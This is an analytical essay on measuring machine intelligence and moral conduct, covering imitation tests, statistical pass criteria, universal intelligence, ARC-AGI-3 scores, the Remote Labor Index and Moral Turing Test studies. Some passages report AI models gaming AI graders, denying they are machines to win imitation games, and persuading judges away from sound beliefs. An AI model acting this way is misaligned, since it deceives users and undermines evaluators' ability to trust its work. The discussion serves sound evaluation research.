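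A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to decide whether a witness is human. It relies on its existing associations with people and machines. If it associates machines with stiff, formal language, it will mistake a machine with a persona prompt for a human, much as people do. It also has no basis for setting how suspicious to be, so it may heavily favour one answer. In the speech study, a version of GPT-4o recognised 96% of the dialogues between humans but only 27% of those with a voice system. Another model, SeaLLMs-Audio, recognised 85% of the dialogues with a voice system but only 11% of the human ones.

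The models that Li and colleagues tested were right 45% of the time on average, which looks worse than chance only because of the mix of dialogues. Two thirds of the test dialogues were artificial, because the researchers had added some made with speech synthesis. A judge who always said "machine" would have been right 67% of the time, more often than any of the nine models. If human and artificial dialogues get equal weight, as they do in the detectability score, the models average about 0.49 and the human judges about 0.72. The prompted models were in effect guessing, and most of them guessed "human" too often.

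Li and colleagues then trained one of the nine, Qwen2.5-Omni, on 1,056 labelled dialogues. The model first learned to predict how people would rate a dialogue on 18 features, such as rhythm and emotional tone, and then to combine these ratings into a verdict. This raised its accuracy from 42% to 96%. Ordinary training on the verdict alone raised it to only 57%, so most of the gain came from the feature ratings.

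Even a little exposure to the task can help a prompted model judge better. Rathi and colleagues found that GPT-4 judged 36.4% of transcripts correctly when it saw each one separately, and 58% when it saw 50 in a row with its own earlier verdicts, although nobody told it which verdicts were correct. In Zhang and colleagues' conversation task, ChatGPT judged poorly with no example and somewhat better than chance after seeing one labelled example.

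Trained judges may learn the habits of particular machines. When Zhang and colleagues tested their classifiers on models left out of the training, the classifiers were less accurate. They still beat people on captions and word associations, but did slightly worse in conversation, where they saw only one sentence at a time and people saw the whole exchange. Part of their advantage also came from having more labelled examples to learn from. When the caption classifier was trained on only as many labelled captions as the human judges had practised on, it did worse than the humans.

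*ИИ всё ещё не умеет убедительно имитировать человеческое общение* (2026) reports lower accuracy for trained judges. Classifiers distinguished real social media replies from those of nine open language models with 70–80% accuracy, even after the researchers had adapted the models to people's individual styles. Emotional tone was the most persistent clue. The methods that made replies harder to detect also made them less similar in meaning to what the real people had written.

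A trained classifier and a human judge may disagree about which machine is the best imitator. BlenderBot was the hardest chatbot for Zhang and colleagues' human judges to detect, and the easiest for their classifier. We may therefore be unable to say which chatbot is most humanlike without specifying who is judging.

### A pass in Finnish

A verdict may depend on the number of games as much as on the judges. Segersven and Henttonen (2026, *Cultural Competence in Context*) ran a three-party test of ChatGPT 5.2 in Finland in May 2026. They expected the model to fail because models have seen much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs greatly from the written language.

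Each participant questioned a hidden human and the model, with no time limit, and gave a verdict after at least three questions. The researchers asked the model to write its own persona prompt, and it described a Finn aged 18 to 35 who uses incomplete sentences, forgets details and avoids lists. This is a notable change from Jones and Bergen's finding that their models could not work out how to seem human on their own. The researchers added one instruction, to match the length of the human's answer.

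In 36 games, judges were right 17 times and wrong 16 times. The researchers counted the other three as undecided because those judges had given the lowest confidence rating. The model passed because the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, which was the criterion the researchers had announced in advance.

The judges' reasons suggest how the model misled them. In 23 exchanges a judge mentioned colloquial Finnish, always as a sign of a human. Of these verdicts, 2 were correct, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. Judges did better when they looked for known limitations of language models. The figures for whole strategies are rough, because the two researchers at first disagreed about how to classify 69 of the 178 explanations, but the mistake about colloquial language is clear.

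### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A significance test measures how surprising the results would be if the judges were only guessing. Seventeen right out of 33 would not be surprising at all from guessing, but it would also not be very surprising from judges with some real ability.

Judges in the Finnish experiment were right in 51.5% of the decided games, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true accuracies that fit the data, runs from about 34% to 69%. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the true accuracy is closer to the top of that range, where judges catch the model more than two times in three, or the bottom, where they pick it as the human nearly two times in three.

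If judges could really identify the model 65% of the time, the experiment, with 33 decided games, would have had only about a one in three chance of finding a significant difference. The model would therefore have passed about two times in three, even though judges could usually identify it. Under this rule, a researcher can make a pass more likely by recruiting fewer judges.

An equivalence test avoids this by reversing the burden of proof. Before the experiment, the researchers choose a margin, the largest difference from chance they will ignore. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the machine passes only if the whole confidence interval lies between 45% and 55%. A small experiment now counts against the machine because its confidence interval is too wide to fit within that range.

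To find out how many games this needs, we can use the usual approximation for an accuracy near 50%, where n is the number of games:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

The 1.96 comes from the choice of a 95% interval. Setting the margin to 0.05 gives

n = 1.96<sup>2</sup> × 0.25 / 0.05<sup>2</sup> = 384.2,

so we need about 385 games, more than ten times as many as in the Finnish test. A margin of 10 points would need 97, and one of 2.5 points would need 1,537, because halving the margin quadruples the number of games.

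The test needs at least 385 games. With that many, the interval extends 5 points on either side of the result, so it fits between 45% and 55% only if judges are right in almost exactly half of the games. Luck will usually move the result a little, even when the machine is indistinguishable from a human. Such a machine would need about 1,050 games to have an 80% chance of passing.

The calculation also assumes that the games are independent, which they aren't if each judge plays several. A judge who believes that only humans use slang will make the same mistake repeatedly. If each judge plays four games, and verdicts by the same judge have a correlation of 0.2, the number of games needed increases by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, from 385 to 616. For the same reason, 72,191 tests by about 1,900 judges give less information than the same number of tests by different people.

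### Making a test repeatable

Someone who repeats an imitation test needs the same kind of judges, or at least a way to tell how the new ones differ. Age and education seem to matter less than experience with AI, so recording only those two isn't enough. One solution is to show every new panel the same set of old transcripts. If the 2026 panel was right about 55% of them and the 2028 panel is right about 70%, a machine's lower win rate in 2028 may only mean that people have become better judges.

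Judges also need a reason to try. The Finnish researchers raffled four €50 gift cards among the participants, whereas Li and colleagues gave players points for correct answers and published a leaderboard. A judge who gains nothing from being right may stop at the first plausible guess, so two experiments with different rewards could produce different verdicts on the same machine.

The Finnish test had no control known to be weak, like ELIZA in Jones and Bergen's study. Segersven and Henttonen recognise that its result could therefore come from either a very good imitator or poor judges. Ideally, a test would include several controls of increasing quality, since the students in Rathi and colleagues' study easily identified ELIZA but were still badly wrong about GPT-4.

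Researchers should also publish the margin, the number of games and the exact prompt before they start. Otherwise they can stop as soon as the result suits them, or decide afterwards that 57% is close enough to 50%. The prompt matters because a new persona can change a win rate as much as a new model can. The Finnish team did fix its pass criterion in advance, and the only problem was that the criterion was weak.

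Finally, they should report how often judges agree about the same witness, which requires showing each conversation to more than one judge. The students in Rathi and colleagues' study agreed with the original judges on 55% of verdicts, barely more than the 50% expected if both had called half of the witnesses human at random. If a machine is indistinguishable from a human, judges may have no basis for agreeing, so low agreement is not necessarily a fault in the test.

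High agreement with low accuracy is more worrying, because it suggests that the judges share a false belief about machines. The Finnish judges who took colloquial language as a sign of a human seem to have had such a belief. A machine that passes for this reason may do just as well with the next hundred judges from the same population, but start to fail once people learn that chatbots can write slang.

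## Can behaviour be measured without asking who seems human?

A behavioural account of intelligence doesn't need judges to decide who seems human, as they do in an imitation test. Solving a puzzle, winning a game and finishing a piece of work are also behaviour, and they can be measured without anyone guessing whether a person or a machine did them.

Imitation can be measured without judges. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe Matt Mahoney's proposal to replace the Turing test with text compression. The better a program predicts what people will write next, the less space it needs to store their text, because it has to record only the information its predictions do not supply. In 2007 the best programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people predicted text well enough to need only about 1 bit. A program that compressed a huge collection of dialogue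 extremely well could predict which replies a person might give, so it could also pass an imitation test. Its score is the size of the compressed file, which does not depend on a judge. But the score still measures resemblance to people, and Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would apply equally to a person, a dog and a robot.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever it interacts with. On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. The best policy with fair coins is always to guess one, but if the coins are biased,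 a good player will eventually notice and change the guess.

The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

where:

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action in light of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward in light of the same history.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
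- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, called the reference machine.

The sum covers infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter halve the weight for each extra bit of program. Their reason is Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the next one, but someone grading an intelligence test would mark that answer wrong.

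A simplified example has only two environments, Left and Switch, each with a left button and a right button. The first press earns nothing, the second can earn 1/2, the third 1/4, and so on, so the total never exceeds 1. Left rewards pressing the left button, and Switch rewards pressing a different button from the one before. If the shortest programs are 3 bits long for Left and 5 bits for Switch (real ones would be longer), the weights are 1/8 and 1/32.

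| Agent | V in Left | V in Switch | Υ | Υ if the program lengths are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses left twice, then adapts | 1 | 1/2 | 9/64 | 6/64 |
| Always presses left | 1 | 0 | 8/64 | 2/64 |
| Presses left, then right, then adapts | 1/2 | 1 | 6/64 | 9/64 |
| Presses at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/64 | 5/64 |

The agent in the first row tries the simpler hypothesis first. In Left, its second press earns a reward, so it stays with the left button and collects the full reward of 1. In Switch, its second press earns nothing, so it starts switching and collects the remaining 1/2. Its score is 1/8 × 1 + 1/32 × 1/2 = 9/64. The agent in the third row learns just as fast but tries the more complicated hypothesis first, so it scores less.

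The agent that never learns comes second only because the example has so few environments. Over the full range it would do badly, as would Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Deep Blue can only play chess, which has little weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe. Legg and Hutter point out that a simple program that records which actions have led to reward would score higher than Deep Blue.

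### Two technical objections and two philosophical ones

Nobody can calculate Υ. To know K(μ), we would have to rule out every shorter program, and we cannot always tell whether a program that is still running will ever produce the right description. Legg and Hutter accept this, but say they are offering a definition, not a test. They compare it with randomness. If we defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of statistical tests, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. They think it is better to define the ideal and accept that our tests only approximate it. This is a good answer for a definition, and it avoids the fault that Block found in operational ones.

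They suggest testing an agent by generating short programs at random, using each as an environment and weighting the agent's results by program length. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that building a practical test is not straightforward. The tester has to choose a programming language, a number of environments and a time limit for each.

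The choice of language matters even in theory, because K depends on the reference machine. The last column of the table shows the results for a machine on which Switch has the 3-bit program and Left has the 5-bit one. The order of the two learners reverses, and the agent that always presses left falls from second place to last, although every agent behaves as before.

Changing the reference machine can greatly alter the weights. It changes the length of any program by at most a fixed number of bits, which mathematicians often treat as harmless, but a difference of 100 bits multiplies or divides a weight by about 10<sup>30</sup>. We could design a reference machine on which the single digit 0 stands for chess and every other program begins with a 1. Chess would then have half of the total weight available, and Deep Blue would be one of the most intelligent agents. Legg and Hutter would exclude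 such a machine by requiring the reference machine to be simple. They expect the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but they concede that nobody has found an elegant solution. The measurement therefore depends partly on the tester's choice of machine, as an imitation test depends on a judge's opinion. But the tester can publish that choice, and anyone who adopts the same machine is measuring the same quantity.

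The appeal to Occam's razor is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects weighting them by simplicity. An environment with a short program may be one that nobody ever meets. Legg and Hutter themselves wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses. If people did score poorly, many readers would conclude that the weights were wrong.

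Removing the judge does not answer Block's lookup-table objection. Legg and Hutter don't care whether an agent "looks intelligent on the inside", and their formula contains nothing about its workings. For any agent with a high score, a table could list what it would do in every possible history up to some distant turn. Since the rewards in each environment have a finite total, and a finite number of environments carry nearly all the weight, a long enough table would score almost as high as the agent it copies. Anyone who thinks such a lookup-table machine is unintelligent will therefore think universal intelligence is the wrong definition, even though it specifies what counts as good behaviour without using mental words.

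### Counting the practice

The AI researcher François Chollet offered a different definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He thinks that a high level of skill shows little about intelligence unless we know how the system came by it, since enough built-in knowledge or enough practice can produce skill at almost anything. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes him as distinguishing intelligence, "which is a process", from skill, which is its output. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In outline, and leaving out the weights he gives to different tasks, a system's intelligence is the average over a range of tasks of

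generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system's training already covers. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system started with, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task of difficulty 0.6, and both started with priors of 0.2. One needed experience of 0.1 and the other 1.0. The first scores 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.1) = 2 and the second scores 0.6 / (0.2 + 1.0) = 0.5. Although they may perform the task identically from now on, the first is four times as intelligent on it.

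On Chollet's account, two systems that would do the same things in every future situation can differ in intelligence because of their pasts or what their makers built into them. A strict behaviourist can't accept this, since it partly agrees with psychologism, Block's view that the processing behind behaviour matters too. The account also gives the result Block wanted for the lookup-table machine. All of the machine's answers are priors and it never has to generalise, so it scores zero, even if its tape came into existence by accident.

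Watching the machine for longer would not help a behaviourist, because the table could include a quick learner's early mistakes and later successes. Observers would then see rapid learning where there was none, and would have to open the machine to find out how much it knew at the start.

*On a measure of intelligence* doubts that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one way intelligence shows itself. Legg and Hutter would also resist part of the proposal. Their formula favours agents that learn from little data, because slow learners lose reward, but they see no reason to score an agent lower for using a lot of computing power. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

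### ARC-AGI-3

Nobody can measure a language model's priors and experience in the units that Chollet's formula requires. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to limit the role of both. The tests require only knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and shapes can be symmetrical, and the organisers keep the scored tasks secret.

This did not fully work for the first two versions, which consisted of puzzles about coloured grids. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 referred in its reasoning to the colours the tests assign to particular numbers, although its prompt contained only the numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI. It had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training. A developer can also have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions, millions of times, until hardly any puzzle is new to it.

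The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games that its makers designed to be unlike existing ones. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player must work out both the rules and the aim. Each game has several levels, and a level's score depends on how many actions the machine needed in comparison with people who were also new to the game:

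level score = (human actions ÷ machine actions)<sup>2</sup>

The ratio is capped at 1.15, which limits the benefit of finding a lucky shortcut. Later levels count more than early ones. When the test came out, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, and leading models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.10% and 0.40%.

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, using a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize's announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Two earlier OpenAI models show the same kind of gap, based on July figures from The Decoder and September figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

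| Model, 2026 | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own run) |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

The game itself records wins and counts moves, so none of these results involved a judge. The two set-ups differ in how much the model can retain. The standard set-up discards the model's private reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes the model writes down. The adapted set-up keeps the private reasoning and condenses it when it becomes too long. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It regards the standard set-up as the way to compare companies on equal terms, and thinks a machine with truly general intelligence should succeed under those conditions.

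That is a sensible way to compare models, but the adapted score seems to be a better measure of whether a model can do what people do. The people who provided the baseline had no notepad, but they could remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

A set-up can also give a model too much help. Researchers wrote software to guide models through some of the public games, and it raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one of them. The model stayed at 0% on another game, which nobody had tailored the software for. Much of the credit for the first result belongs to the people who wrote the software, so the official scores exclude such help.

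The scoring rule matters as much as the set-up. A machine that completes every level of every game but takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%. It would score 50% without the squaring, and 100% if only completion counted. Ten people tried each game, and the organisers kept a game if at least two of them finished it. For each level, they based the human baseline on a middling player among those who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. The claim that "humans can solve 100%" of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all.

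The organisers also had to choose a measure of efficiency, and they counted moves. With the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This surprised ARC Prize's staff, who had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. But the model cost far more than people did. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, whereas people were paid about $13 for each game they tried and another $5 if they finished it. Counting moves also leaves out the relevant experience a model gained in training, all of which Chollet's own formula would include. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore impressive evidence that a model can work out unfamiliar rules quickly, but it doesn't show that the model acquired this ability as efficiently as a person does.

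*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that the whole series may measure a talent for one class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence. ARC Prize agrees that a perfect score would not prove that a machine has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

### Results that a program can check

Checking a formal proof requires even less from the tester than a game does. The author writes each step in a precise language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by permitted rules. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* announced that the company's models had put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into this form in 30 hours. BusinessToday's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* adds that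 the work used 1,000 copies of the model.

A proof checker doesn't have the judge's two error rates in any ordinary sense. It gives the same verdict every time, is unaffected by a confident style, and rejects proofs that only look correct. Practice is also no longer a way to cheat, because a new proof that passes is correct even if the model trained on a million similar ones.

People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intend. Suppose someone wants a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines "prime" to include every odd number. The statement becomes trivial, and the checker will rightly accept a proof of it. We also can't tell from a correct proof whose ideas it contains. Andrew Wiles had proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, so Anthropic's models were translating and completing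 an argument that mathematicians already had.

### Results that people judge

Most paid work has no such checker. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which judges consider its work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

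The judges here are not trying to detect a machine, so it gains nothing from using slang, making typing mistakes or hiding knowledge. They can also compare a finished piece of work with a real example. But they still have to decide what is good enough, so the result depends on who is judging.

Judges' mistakes matter more when scores are low. Suppose that judges wrongly accept 2% of inadequate work and wrongly reject 10% of good work. If a share p of the machine's work is good enough, the reported score will be 0.9p + 0.02(1 − p). A score of 2.5% then corresponds to a true share of about 0.6%, so most of the accepted projects were mistakes. A score of 41.3% corresponds to about 45%. Errors of this size could not have produced the rise between the two years. Misjudgement could explain it only if judges had become far more lenient, or if inadequate work had become far harder to distinguish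 from good work.

The second possibility deserves attention because developers can train a model on graders' approval. Mowshowitz finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which is not always what the user wanted. A hurried judge may accept a report that has a persuasive summary but a wrong figure deep in the text. This is also a problem of mimicry, with the machine imitating good work instead of a person.

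The standard can also change the result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation where she works, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The tasks differed from those in the Remote Labor Index, so the two results don't conflict, but whether a model is "as good as a professional" evidently depends on the professional and the employer.

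A useful control would be to give some of the same projects to a second group of professionals and have the judges assess their work in the same way. If the judges found the second professional's work at least as good as the first's only 60% of the time, we should expect a competent person to score 60%, not 100%, and a machine's score of 41.3% would be more than two thirds of that.

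## Does seeming human show that a machine acts well?

A machine that behaves exactly as people do will sometimes lie, lose its temper and make careless mistakes. Suppose someone claims that a pharmacy's help-line chatbot will recommend a dangerous dose in fewer than one conversation in 100,000. If human pharmacists make that mistake once in 10,000 conversations (an invented figure), a chatbot that imitates them perfectly will make it ten times as often as the claim allows. The chatbot may also do far more harm in total than any one pharmacist, because it can hold millions of conversations a year.

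Judges in an imitation test would probably never see the dangerous advice. Jones and Bergen's judges mostly made small talk, and nobody can tell from a chat about the weekend how a witness would handle a prescription.

### An honest machine loses

In a Turing test, a judge can ask, "Are you a machine?", and a machine that answers truthfully loses. Cameron Jones told UC San Diego that the test is "a game about lying for the models", and that they seem to be really good at it.

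Passing an imitation test can be evidence against a machine's honesty. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, judges asked outright whether the witness was human in 19% of games. Suppose half of all machines admit what they are when asked, the other half deny it, and they are otherwise equally humanlike. If the deniers win 50% of their games, the honest machines win half of the 81% of games in which nobody asks and none of the others, or 40.5% overall. A single win then lowers the probability that a machine is honest from 50% to about 45%, and ten wins in a row lower it to about 11% if the games are independent. Repeated wins in this example therefore weaken the case for honesty, even though they strengthen the case for intelligence by making luck a less likely explanation.

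A defender can reply that a denial within the game isn't really a lie, because the judge knows that one witness is pretending, just as an actor who says "I am the Prince of Denmark" deceives nobody. This is fair, but it means that the test measures only a capacity to deceive. A safety claim is about what a system is disposed to do, and a machine that pretends in a game may or may not pretend to a customer.

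The safeguards that developers add can also make a machine lose the imitation game. Zhang and colleagues' judges, for example, recognised GPT-3.5-Turbo partly because it identified itself as an AI program. A developer who cares only about passing the test therefore has a reason to remove behaviour that many users would want.

Pantsar, a philosopher, asks why we should connect intelligence with the ability to deceive. He proposes introducing an AI to a community of people and passing it if they can't identify it as a computer after enough interactions. This removes the contest between witnesses, but an honest machine would apparently still fail as soon as someone asked whether it was a computer.

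### The Moral Turing Test

Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a more direct test of conduct, the Moral Turing Test, in 2000. A good chess computer wins games and a good robotic vacuum cleaner leaves clean floors, but *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) points out that nobody has a comparable specification of moral behaviour. People disagree, for instance, about whether a household robot should rush to help a stranger if this delays its owner's errands. Allen, Varner and Zinser used a judge to avoid settling such disagreements, much as Turing had used one to avoid defining thought.

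It comes in three versions:

1. The judge talks to a human and a machine about morality only. The machine passes if judges can't identify it more often than chance.
2. The judge reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant things that a human and a machine actually did, with every clue to their identity removed. The pass criterion is the same.
3. In the comparative version, the judge says whether one agent is less moral than the other. The machine passes if judges don't rate it as the less moral one.

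Allen, Varner and Zinser introduced the second version because the first depends too much on skill in conversation. They then saw that judges might recognise a machine because it consistently acted *better* than a person would, for example by returning every lost wallet, and it would be absurd to fail it for that. The comparative version avoids this problem. An honest machine can also pass it, since the judge no longer has to mistake the machine for a human.

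They also worried that matching people might be too low a standard for a machine. Changing the question doesn't fully remove this worry, because the result still depends on which human provides the comparison, and almost any machine would look good beside a habitual thief. An overall score can also hide serious failures. Suppose judges prefer the machine's conduct in 95 pairs out of 100, but in the other five it walked past an injured child. The machine passes easily if we count pairs. We could instead require that it never do worse than the human, but then hardly any person could pass either.

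A machine's score also depends on the judges' morals. In a society that accepted slavery, judges might have marked a machine down for helping a slave escape.

### Should we inspect the design instead?

*Against the moral Turing test* (Arnold and Scheutz, 2016) objects to using imitation as a basis for moral evaluation at all, even when the judges read about actions. A machine could pass by deception, or by reaching acceptable answers through poor reasoning. A machine that could behave better than people might also have to behave worse to pass. For example, a care-home robot might detect a change in someone's breathing long before a nurse would, but have to delay raising the alarm to seem human.

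Arnold and Scheutz propose verification as a better standard. Designers would build a system to represent its norms explicitly and make its decisions from them, in a way that other people can see. An inspector could then find out whether the care-home robot would put a resident's safety above her privacy if the two conflicted.

One possible answer is that a machine's moral reasoning doesn't need to be genuine. Allen and colleagues set that question aside and say the engineering task is to make machines act *as if* they were moral agents. For safety this seems right, since a wrong dose harms a patient even if the machine's moral reasoning is genuine. But this answers only part of the objection, because if a system produces good answers by poor reasoning, we have less reason to expect good answers in situations the judges didn't try.

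A better reply is that we already trust people based on their behaviour, without examining their brains. Parents, for example, choose a babysitter by talking to her and calling her references. Bohn (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, defends the test on broadly behavioural grounds, as a good test of what is sufficient for an AI to act morally. The babysitter comparison works best when we have a long record of what a machine has done in many real situations. That record would be good evidence, though comparing it with a human's would add little and asking someone to identify the human's would add nothing.

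Inspection also has limits. A language model's decisions come from billions of learnt numbers, so an inspector has no list of norms to read. Even a system with such a list might apply it badly, and the list might omit something important. Engineers study a bridge's plans and also drive loaded lorries over it. Similarly, there is no reason to choose between inspecting a machine and testing its behaviour.

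Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that the test measures whether a machine can call actions right or wrong, not whether it performs right actions. Someone can say that helping people is good and never help anyone. This objection rules out the first version as a test of conduct. They make the same objection to the second version because its judges see only descriptions. This is less convincing, since the descriptions are of what the machine actually did, and juries also judge past actions from descriptions. The reliability of these judgments depends on whether the descriptions are accurate and who selected them.

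### When people rate a machine's moral answers

Experiments so far have mostly tested what machines say about morality. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, gave 286 American adults a comparative test and then an identification test. The tests covered five moral offences, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five acts that broke only a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. For each act, participants read two short passages explaining why it was or was not wrong, one by GPT-4 and one by a student on an introductory philosophy course. The researchers chose the best passages from 68 students but used GPT-4's first answer each time.

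Participants first compared the passages without knowing that a machine was involved, and only seven guessed that one was. They rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, rational, fair and trustworthy, and thought the writer more virtuous. The preference was moderate. Across the ten pairs, the average participant chose GPT-4's passage as more intelligent about three more times than the student's, and its writer as more virtuous about one more time. Ratings of compassion, emotion and bias did not differ significantly.

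The researchers then told participants that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked them to identify it. Participants were right 71% of the time on average, with accuracy ranging from 58% to 82% across the pairs. GPT-4 therefore passed a comparative test but failed an identification test, even though the answers and judges were the same in both.

Aharoni and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have failed because its answers seemed better. If the machine's passage is calm and thorough and the human's is a little muddled, a judge who expects that difference will correctly identify the machine. To pass, GPT-4 might have had to give moral answers that people liked less.

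The results only partly support this explanation. If perceived quality were the main clue, participants should have identified GPT-4 most easily where they preferred it most. They preferred it more strongly on the moral offences, but were slightly better at identifying it on the conventional ones (about 73% against 70%). When participants were asked how the passages differed, 70% mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students', even though the researchers had set the model a length limit. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the high ratings to style. If that is right, the same polished prose may have both led participants to prefer GPT-4's passages and helped them identify which ones it wrote.

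An introductory philosophy student is also an easy opponent. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with a harder one, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in *The New York Times* as "The Ethicist". The study had 900 people rate advice on 50 dilemmas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, participants rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, but there was no significant difference in nuance.

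These raters were members of the public, who might miss flaws that a specialist would see. For *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) therefore also recruited business students and a panel of 17 academics and clergy. They used 20 of Appiah's columns, all published after GPT-4's release so that the model could not have memorised them, and showed the model one of his replies so that it would write in a similar style. The raters didn't know who had written each reply.

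Ratings of usefulness did not differ significantly between GPT-4's advice and the professional ethicist's. When raters had to choose between the two on the same dilemma, they chose GPT-4's advice 57% of the time (60% for the public, 51% for the business students and 56% for the experts). Only 11 experts made these choices, so their result is compatible with a clear preference for either source. Still, GPT-4 did about as well as the ethicist when its style was similar to his, which makes it harder to attribute all such results to polished writing.

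In a second experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues varied what participants knew.

| What participants saw | Share of choices favouring the human |
|---|---|
| Only the dilemma | 72.6% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 53.2% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 46.3% |

Part of the drop from the first row to the second may come from a change of question. The researchers asked the first group whom they would rather hear from and the second group which advice was more useful, so the drop may not measure only how far good advice overcomes distrust of machines. The last two groups answered the same question about the same advice. Knowing the source moved their choices by about seven percentage points, so a comparative moral test can give a different result if the judges know which agent is the machine.

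A model can be rated highly even if its moral judgements don't match people's. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared how two older OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, and 940 people rated 60 situations. The models' ratings rose and fell with the human ones, but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 cases. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad ones as worse. Someone who only checked whether the models called theft wrong and charity right would have missed these differences, but a system that used the same ratings to decide how severely to punish a theft could make serious mistakes.

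None of these studies followed anyone who took the advice, or gave a model any power to act on its own judgement.

### Judges can be moved as well as fooled

A judge in an imitation game can be wrong about which witness is the machine. In a comparative moral test, the judge also provides the standard for what counts as moral, and a persuasive witness might change that standard. Suppose a machine recommends that a woman stop visiting her difficult father, and argues so well that the judge, who used to think such visits were a duty, now agrees. The judge will rate the advice as moral whether the machine has taught the judge something or talked the judge out of a sound belief.

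People who have just talked to a very persuasive system may rate it more on how well it argues than on how good its advice is, so relying on their approval is risky.

Persuasion doesn't necessarily explain the ratings of moral advice. Aharoni and colleagues' participants read a few sentences at a time and could not reply, so GPT-4 had little opportunity to persuade them. As a precaution, longer tests could have a separate panel write down what good advice must include before anyone sees the machine's advice. For a question about a dying relative, the panel might require the advice to mention the relative's wishes. Judges could then check for this, however moving the rest of the answer was.

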